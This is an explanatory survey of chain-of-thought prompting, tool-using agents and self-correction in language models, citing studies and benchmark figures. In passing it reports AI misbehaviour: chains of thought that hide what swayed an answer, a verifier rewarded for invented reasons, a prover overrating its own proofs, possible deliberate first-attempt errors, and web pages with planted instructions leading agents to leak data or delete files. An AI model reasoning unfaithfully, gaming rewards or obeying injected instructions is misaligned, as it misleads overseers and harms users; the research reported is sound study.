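In 2024, Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on chain-of-thought prompting and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Written steps helped a great deal in mathematics and logic but much less elsewhere. On MMLU, they made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

Wei and colleagues' 2022 tests already pointed this way. On CommonsenseQA, a chain of thought raised PaLM's score only from 78.1% to 79.9% and lowered InstructGPT's from 79.5% to 73.5%. But PaLM improved more on some other tasks outside mathematics, from 68.6% to 77.8% on questions that require combining several facts and from 80.5% to 95.4% on judging whether sentences about sports were plausible. The theory suggests that the gains vary because intermediate results are useful when later steps depend on them, and recalling a single fact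 involves no later steps.

### Problems unlike the training data

*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) raises a more fundamental objection, that chain-of-thought prompts only make a model imitate patterns of reasoning from its training text, which may not work on unfamiliar problems. Zhao and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training small language models from scratch on puzzles about shifting and rearranging letters. The models did well on puzzles like those in their training data, but when the combination of operations or the length changed, they often wrote fluent steps that led to wrong answers.

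Since the researchers controlled all the training data, these are clear failures to generalise. They are weaker evidence about large models, which train on far more varied text. After seeing examples of joining the last letters of two words, PaLM was right nearly 100% of the time with two words and 63% of the time with four. Wei and colleagues left open whether such a model is "actually" reasoning.

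Fortnow counts 372 major open problems solved in OpenAI's October 2026 release. Because these problems were open, their solutions could not have been in the training text. The model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, but its successes are hard to reconcile with the claim that models succeed only on familiar problems. Its proofs may still combine familiar patterns, though imitation would then be a much more powerful method than that claim implies.

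### Faithfulness

A chain of thought looks like an explanation of the model's answer. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what actually determined that answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. Biased prompts like this lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points.

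Reasoning models have the same fault. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

An incomplete chain of thought can still be part of the model's calculation. Wei and colleagues' models did better only when the reasoning came before the answer, so they must have used it. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the network has layers, the model has to store intermediate results in the text, which makes the chain harder to fake. A model can use a hint without such steps, by copying the answer. Tests with hints therefore show that a chain can omit an important influence, but they don't measure how often chains misrepresent long calculations.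 Even necessary steps might not mean what a reader takes them to mean. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes chains of thought as a possible record of a model's thinking, but calls making them more faithful and complete "highly nontrivial".

### Asking reasoning models for steps

Reasoning models write a chain of thought without being asked, so "Let's think step by step" has become largely redundant for them. OpenAI tells developers that these models do not need the instruction. In 2025, Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School found that asking reasoning models to think step by step made responses take 20% to 80% longer, with little or no gain in accuracy on difficult science questions.

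Asking for step-by-step reasoning is still useful with models that weren't trained to reason before answering, and with models whose reasoning a developer has turned off to save time. It can also make a reasoning model show its work to the user, since many services hide or summarise the original reasoning. The model writes this explanation after the reasoning, so it may differ from the steps that led to the answer.

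## Models that call tools and take actions, from 2021

A chain of thought lets a model work in more steps, but every step still comes from the model's own parameters. The model can make mistakes in long multiplication, and its parameters hold no information about events after its training. Ordinary software is better at arithmetic and at looking up recent events. In a tool call, a model writes a request to outside software, such as a calculator or search engine, and a program adds the result to the model's context. An agent is a model that works in a loop, receiving the result of each action before it chooses the next.

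### Looking things up and running code

Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation in 2020. Their system turned a question into a vector, compared it with the vectors of 21 million passages from Wikipedia, and gave the closest passages to a network that wrote the answer. A formula combined the passages:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

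The sum runs over the retrieved passages. Because the search is part of the formula, training on questions and answers also taught the system what to retrieve. GPT-3 narrowly beat this system on trivia and lost to it on Natural Questions. The system was also easy to update by replacing its copy of Wikipedia. The researchers asked it who held 82 political posts that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. It got about 70% right with a copy from the right year and 12% or less with a copy from the wrong year.

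OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, chose what to look up. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by people using a text-only web browser, with commands to search, follow links and quote passages. They also trained a reward model on human preferences and used it to pick the highest-scoring of 64 answers. Judges preferred these answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time.

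For arithmetic, Gao and colleagues (2022) had a model write its reasoning as a Python program, then ran the program to get the answer. For the problem about Roger's tennis balls, the program would contain a line such as `balls = 5 + 2 * 3`. On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, this raised the score of OpenAI's Codex from 65.6% with an ordinary chain of thought to 72.0%. When the researchers replaced the numbers with much larger ones, Codex scored 23.1% with a chain of thought and 61.2% with programs. The model still had to work out what to calculate, so the gain was modest when the numbers were small.

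### ReAct

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) combined written reasoning with actions. They gave Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM a few handwritten examples that alternated between thoughts, actions and observations. When answering questions, the model could take three actions: search for a Wikipedia page and get its first five sentences, look up a word on that page, or finish with an answer.

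One question is what, besides the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was originally designed for. The wording in the table is shortened.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find the program. | search[Apple Remote] | The remote was designed for Front Row, a media program. |
| 2 | I need to find what else controls Front Row. | search[Front Row] | There is no such page. Similar titles include "Front Row (software)". |
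| 3 | I should try the software page. | search[Front Row (software)] | The Apple Remote or the keyboard's function keys control it. |
| 4 | The answer is the function keys. | finish[keyboard function keys] | |

The model writes each thought and action. A program then pauses the model, runs the search and adds the observation to the text. A thought changes nothing outside the text, but it stays in the context, where later steps can use it. In step 3, for example, the model recovers from a failed search. With a chain of thought alone, PaLM wrote without checking that the remote was designed for Apple TV, and gave a wrong answer. With actions but no thoughts, it made the same searches and then answered "yes".

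HotpotQA consists of questions that require combining facts from at least two Wikipedia pages. In Fever, the task is to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Method | HotpotQA | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning alone (chain of thought) | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Vote among 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
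| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, with a vote if it finds no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote, with ReAct if there is no majority | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best system trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 |

ReAct beat acting alone on both tests, but it was slightly worse than chain-of-thought reasoning alone on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues read 200 solutions to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain of thought, and often involved the model repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. Combining the two methods worked best because they failed in different ways.

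ReAct did better on tasks made up of actions. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as finding a sheet of paper and examining it under a desk lamp, and a chore can take more than 50 actions. ReAct completed 57% of the games on average over six prompts and 71% with the best prompt. The best prompt without thoughts completed 45%, and BUTLER, a system trained on 100,000 demonstrations of each type of chore, completed 37%. In WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products, ReAct bought an item that met every requirement 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% without thoughts and 59.6% for expert humans.

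*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains. In its experiments on ALFWorld, success depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the new task, not on alternating thoughts with actions or on the content of the thoughts. Even replacing words with synonyms could hurt performance. These results are a good reason to doubt that ReAct prompts taught a model to plan. But similarity can't fully explain the original results, because the prompts without thoughts used the same examples.

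Fine-tuning made models less dependent on examples in the prompt. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 of ReAct's successful solutions. On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method tested on the 62-billion-parameter model.

### Toolformer

Writing examples of tool use by hand is expensive, and people may not know when a tool would help a model. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model create its own training data. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. The method has four steps:

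1. **Propose calls.** A prompt with a few examples asks the model to insert calls into ordinary web text. The program picks the positions where the model gives a high probability to starting a call, and samples several calls at each.
2. **Run them.** The program sends every call to its tool and records the result.
3. **Filter them.** The program keeps a call only if its result makes the following text easier to predict by a set margin.
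4. **Fine-tune.** The model trains on the original text with the surviving calls and results inserted.

The filter compares two losses. L⁺ is the loss on the following text when the model has the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss with no call, or with the call but no result, whichever is lower. The program keeps the call if:

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is the margin. Both losses are weighted averages over the next five tokens, with weights of 0.33, 0.27, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07, so a call has to come just before the text it helps with.

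One of the web texts states that the Nile has an approximate length of 6,853 kilometres. Before the number, the model proposed asking the question-answering system for the length of the Nile, and the system returned "6,853 km". The published score for this call, L⁻ − L⁺, is 2.08. The probabilities below are invented, but they give the same score:

| Next token | Weight | Probability without the call | Probability with the result |
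|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| , | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 853 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| kilometers | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| , | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The weighted average of the negative log probabilities is a loss of 2.21 without the call and 0.13 with the result. If asking the question without getting an answer doesn't lower the loss, L⁻ is 2.21 and the difference is 2.08. This exceeds a margin of 1, so the call stays in the training data.

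The filter needs no human judgement, and it mostly gives sensible results. A call dividing 735 by 499, placed just before the text gives the answer, 1.47, scored 1.59. A call dividing 85 by 23 in a sentence about "85 patients (23%)" scored −0.02, because the result had nothing to do with what followed. A useless search about a "fast train" still scored 0.92, so a low margin would let some unhelpful calls through. The method also wastes a lot of text, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

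After fine-tuning, the model writes tool calls as it generates text. When it writes the symbol that introduces a result, a program pauses generation, runs the tool and inserts the answer. The table compares Toolformer with the original GPT-J and with GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger and had no tools. The scores are percentages, and no model had examples in its prompt.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls off | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
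|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts (T-REx) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Arithmetic problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Arithmetic problems (SVAMP) | 5.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| Questions about dates | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

Toolformer clearly beat GPT-3 on tasks where a tool could supply the answer directly. It used the calculator on 97.9% of the arithmetic problems. On T-REx it nearly always called the question-answering system, a language model trained on factual questions, so a second model supplied much of the knowledge. For Natural Questions and trivia, the researchers turned that system off and Toolformer relied on Wikipedia search. GPT-3 did better on these questions, probably because the search engine was simple and Toolformer could make only one call per question.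 Toolformer could not rephrase a failed search, as PaLM did in the ReAct example, or pass one tool's result to another.

When Schick and colleagues applied the method to smaller models, those with fewer than about 775 million parameters gained almost nothing from tools other than Wikipedia search.

### Tool calls become a standard feature

OpenAI added tool calls, which it named "function calling", to its API in June 2023. The developer describes each function's name, purpose and inputs, and the model can respond with the name of a function and values for its inputs. The developer's program then determines whether to run the function. Other companies added similar features, and tool use no longer required a special prompt or a model trained for five particular tools.

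Each application still needed its own connection to each tool, so five applications and twenty tools could require 100 connectors. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets any compatible application find out what a tool offers and call it. The shared standard reduces those 100 connectors to 25 implementations, one for each application and each tool. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025, and Anthropic handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation that December.

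Developers also began to train tool use with reinforcement learning. The model uses real tools to attempt a task, such as fixing a bug, and a program checks the outcome, such as by running tests. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the actions that led to success. Toolformer's filter favors calls that help predict the next few words, but reinforcement learning can reward a search whose result becomes useful twenty steps later. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning to train its o3 model in both how and when to use tools.

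These changes made long-running agents practical, especially for programming. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Actions bring risks that text alone does not. A web page can contain instructions aimed at the model, and a model that follows them may send out private data or delete files. Yao and colleagues anticipated harmful actions of this general kind and limited their experiments to Wikipedia and the simulated shop, where the model could not make real purchases.

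### The model and the system around it

GPT-3 makes mistakes in long sums when it answers on its own, but a system that lets it use a calculator doesn't have to make them. Similarly, a model that doesn't know about recent events can look them up if it has a search tool. Tools also change the theoretical limits, because a tool can run a calculation with far more steps than the model could write out and return only the result.

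A model that uses tools has to choose the right one, give it the right inputs, notice when a result is wrong and decide when to stop. ReAct failed at this when it repeated actions or ran fruitless searches. Tools made some old weaknesses matter much less, but they exposed others that tests with a single question and answer could not reveal.

Tool use and the programs that call a model in a loop also made scores harder to interpret. Adding written thoughts to the prompt greatly improved PaLM's results on ALFWorld, with no change to the model. Later methods changed the loop too. Reflexion, for example, has the model criticize its own failed attempt in writing before it tries again. Anyone who claims that a language model can or cannot do something now has to specify its tools, the program that runs the loop and how many attempts the model gets.

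### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models together with their tools. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates each agent's time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR uses well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then attempts every task six times, using a loop such as ReAct or a coding product such as Claude Code.

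METR fits a curve to the results. The formula given by METR (2026) is equivalent to:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, an invented value, the agent succeeds on 50% of 12-hour tasks and 80% of 3-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon does not necessarily work for 12 hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

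| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. It attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and recovering better from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

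The newest figures are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR has few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take on them. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new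 AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

Two reanalyses indicate that METR's doubling time is fairly solid for these tasks, but that equal doublings do not represent equal gains in ability. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR handles uncertain human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

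METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions and a program can mark the results, while an employee has to deal with colleagues, unclear goals and years of background. METR reports that agents do much worse when people grade the work as a whole. Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested six models on its own office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

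*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with forecasts based on METR's trend. One forecast put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes on the companies' own work. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a general index of benchmark scores, not a METR measurement. Tasks that nobody could complete can also lower an 80% horizon. If a fifth of the requests inside a company lack necessary information, an agent cannot succeed on more than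 80% of even the shortest ones.

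## Models that criticise and revise their own answers, from 2022

In 2022, researchers began using models to write critiques of answers, including their own. A critique can help a person judge an answer, help produce training data, or prompt a model to revise an answer before the user sees it. This last use became popular in 2023 because it needed no training. Later that year, researchers at Google DeepMind found that such revision often made answers to reasoning problems worse, unless something outside the model showed which answers were wrong.

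### Helping people find flaws

Someone checking a summary of a long text may not read all of it, and may miss what the summary leaves out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) fine-tuned models to point out such flaws. In one example, a summary describes a story about a quiet king as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

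In "Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" (2022), researchers asked labellers to list the flaws in summaries and showed some of them eight critiques written by a model. Those labellers found about 50% more flaws than labellers who saw no critiques. To check that these flaws were real, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. Labellers found that flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them.

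Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. Only large models could use critiques to improve a summary, but writing eight new summaries and picking the best worked about as well. The measurements also suggested that models could sometimes tell that a summary was bad without being able to explain why.

### Training on revised answers

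At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used critiques to train a model to avoid harmful answers. RLHF usually needs tens of thousands of human judgements. They replaced the judgements about harm with 16 written principles, which they called a constitution:

1. **Revise.** A model trained only to be helpful answers a request designed to provoke a harmful answer. The next prompts ask it to criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite it. In one example, the model recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. Its critique calls this an invasion of privacy, and the revised answer advises against it.
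2. **Fine-tune.** A pretrained model trains on the revised answers, four for each of about 183,000 requests, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.
3. **Compare.** The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and another model uses one of the principles to choose the less harmful one.
4. **Reinforce.** These choices and human judgements of helpfulness train a reward model, and reinforcement learning continues as in RLHF.

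Crowdworkers rated the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human judgements of harm, and it almost never dodged a question. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the people who made the older judgements had probably rewarded evasion. Too much reinforcement learning made the model preachy, with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

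The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and the largest models did about as well when they rewrote an answer without criticising it first. Such mistakes are tolerable in training because the revised answers only have to be better on average, but a user who gets a single revised answer may get one that is worse than the original.

### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a critique to improve an answer immediately. The same model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, up to four times. In one example, the model comments that a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one by one is slow and that the formula n(n + 1)/2 would be better, then rewrites the program to use the formula.

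These are GPT-4's scores on five of the seven tasks, in per cent:

| Task | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making a program faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.9 | 93.1 |

GPT-4 also judged the conversation replies, so the gain on that task may partly reflect its own preferences. Specific comments helped most. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2% with specific comments and 31.2% with general ones.

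Scores on mathematics problems barely improved because the models rarely detected their own errors. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the solutions was that everything looked good. Scores rose by more than five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

### Reflexion and its outside signals

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gave a model several attempts at each task. After a failure, the model wrote a note about what went wrong, and the program included the latest notes in the next prompt. In the household game ALFWorld, one task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The model picked up the mug but tried to use the lamp at the wrong desk. Its note recorded that the lamp was on desk 1, and the second attempt succeeded.

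In most of the experiments, something outside the model showed whether an attempt had failed:

| Task | Outside signal | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | The game reports success, and a rule catches repeated actions and attempts of over 30 actions | about 75% | 97% |
| Questions that combine facts (HotpotQA) | A program compares the answer with the correct one | 39% | 51% |
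| Python programs (HumanEval) | A program runs up to six tests written by the model | 80% | 91% |
| Python programs (MBPP) | The same | 80% | 77% |

The HotpotQA signal would not be available in normal use, because it depends on the correct answer, which users don't have when they ask a question. The programming signal is realistic, but its reliability depends on the tests the model writes. On MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, so the model often stopped revising too early. On HumanEval, the figure was 1%.

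Another experiment used 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with Reflexion. Removing the notes from Reflexion lowered the score to 60%, and removing the tests instead lowered it to 52%. Without test results, GPT-4 could not tell when a program was already right, and its changes broke working programs.

### Revising without help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether such methods still worked without a signal. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. In one version, a program stopped the process as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The scores are percentages of right answers:

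| Model and test | First answer | Stopped when right | One unaided revision | Two unaided revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
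| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | not tested | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | not tested | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 62.0 | not tested | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | not tested | 37.5 | 36.5 |

No model ended above its first score without help. Most of the tests had only 100 or 200 questions, so the smallest drops could be chance, but every change after two rounds was a drop. Other wordings of the request to review also lowered the scores.

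Guessing would have produced some of the gain when the model was told that an answer was wrong. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that guessed among the options it had not yet tried would correct half its errors in two rounds. GPT-3.5 corrected 57%.

Huang and colleagues found two other problems with earlier claims. When several copies of a model debated an answer, they scored 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses per question, while a simple vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. Self-Refine's result on writing sentences with given concepts also depended on a first prompt that did not clearly ask for all the concepts. With that prompt, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. A clearer first prompt scored 81.8% without revision, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

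### When revision helps

Suppose a model's accuracy is a. Revision spoils a share f of its right answers and repairs a share r of its wrong ones. The new accuracy is:

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r

This is higher than a only if:

(1 − a)r > af

For example, a model with 95% accuracy answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. If revision spoils 1% of those, it loses 9.5 right answers. It must then repair more than 9.5 of only 50 wrong ones, or 19%. The required repair rate rises steeply with accuracy:

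| Accuracy before revision | Repairs needed if 1% of right answers are spoiled |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 1% |
| 80% | more than 4% |
| 95% | more than 19% |
| 99% | more than 99% |

GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly, but only 183 after revising its answers once. It must therefore have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones, and to break even it would have had to correct at least eight of the nine it originally got wrong. If a signal stops the process when an answer is right, no right answers are lost and any correction raises the score.

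### Training models to correct themselves

A year later, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues trained models to revise their answers without outside feedback in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They first tried fine-tuning on examples of wrong solutions followed by right ones. The models learned mainly to leave their answers unchanged, and learning to correct an earlier model's mistakes did not help them much in correcting their own.

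Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The first rewards a correct second attempt while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, so that the model learns to change its answers. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (score of second attempt − score of first attempt)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If α is 2, for illustration, the second attempt earns 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one and −2 for changing a right one to a wrong one. First-attempt accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 60.0% with or without the bonus, although the bonus could in principle encourage deliberate mistakes in the first attempt.

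The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH. The last three columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Spoiled, f | Repaired, r | r needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 9.7% | 33.3% |
| Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 8.0% | 6.8% | 8.9% |
| Fine-tuning on corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 6.9% | 11.3% | 7.6% |
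| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 14.5% | 3.5% |

SCoRe succeeded on MATH mostly because the model stopped changing right answers to wrong ones. On HumanEval, with Gemini 1.0 Pro, improvement at fixing wrong answers contributed more, and revision raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%. The training used the correct answers, but the model did not see them when tested. Self-correction later appeared during DeepSeek-R1's training, which did not specifically reward it.

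### Mistakes in a model's own text

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the knowledge or because it does not use it. To separate the two, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical mistakes, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. The size of the "blind spot" is:

1 − (accuracy with the mistake in its own answer / accuracy with the mistake in the user's message)

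If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time in one case and 20% in the other, its blind spot would be 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training.

Tsui traces this blind spot to training data. In ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contains none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these datasets reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

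Every answer in this test contained a mistake, so the test can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than natural ones. When Tsui presented models with their own uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Most natural errors may therefore come from a lack of knowledge after all.

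### Checking proofs

Mathematical proofs are hard to check because they often have no final number to compare with a known answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could earn a full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for an invented reason, so the team trained another model to check whether the flaws it reported were real.

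The model that writes proofs had a similar weakness. When asked to assess its own proof, it tended to call it correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues then rewarded it for honest assessment as well:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The assessment score is high if the model gives its proof the same score as the verifier does and reports real flaws. A worthless proof described as perfect earns 0, and the same proof with an accurate account of its flaws earns 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

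For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, checked each 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. Experts confirmed the final proofs. When the system failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real flaws in its attempt.

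### Evidence from 2026

Unaided revision still has mixed results. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. In one successful case, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 corrected 48.1% of its wrong GSM8K answers and changed 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. Firmer instructions to change an answer increased new errors more than corrections.

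Some reported gains come from making answers readable rather than correcting them. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes a test in which revision raised the score of a large model, Hy3, by eight points on GSM8K. The paper attributes the whole gain to answers that a program could not read until the model rewrote them. Where the program could read both the original and the revised answer, the model never changed its answer.

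High accuracy also leaves little room for improvement. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors, a smaller share than two weaker models. At that rate, revision raises accuracy only if it makes fewer than about 1.1% of the right answers wrong. But *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found gains on selected tasks, most consistently where answers were easy to check.

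Outside feedback helps only if it is accurate and the model uses it properly. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected about 6% of its wrong ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave models a tool that checks web links. GPT-5.1 finished with 0.6% dead links, while the smaller GPT-5-nano finished with 7.5% because it kept proposing links that the tool had rejected.

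### Whether errors must accumulate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that long outputs from language models are bound to go wrong. In his argument, errors compound over tokens as they do over the steps in a chain of thought. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), a reply to this argument, cites a text in which LeCun calls such models "exponentially diverging and doomed".

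The calculation again assumes that errors are independent and permanent. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states that a model cannot roll back an early error. A model generally cannot delete a token it has written, but it can write "Wait, that should be 12" and continue from the corrected number.

Self-correction therefore removes the assumption that errors are permanent. Suppose that at each step a solution on the right track goes wrong with probability f, and one on the wrong track recovers with probability r. If pₜ is the probability of being on the right track after t steps, then:

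pₜ₊₁ = (1 − f)pₜ + r(1 − pₜ)

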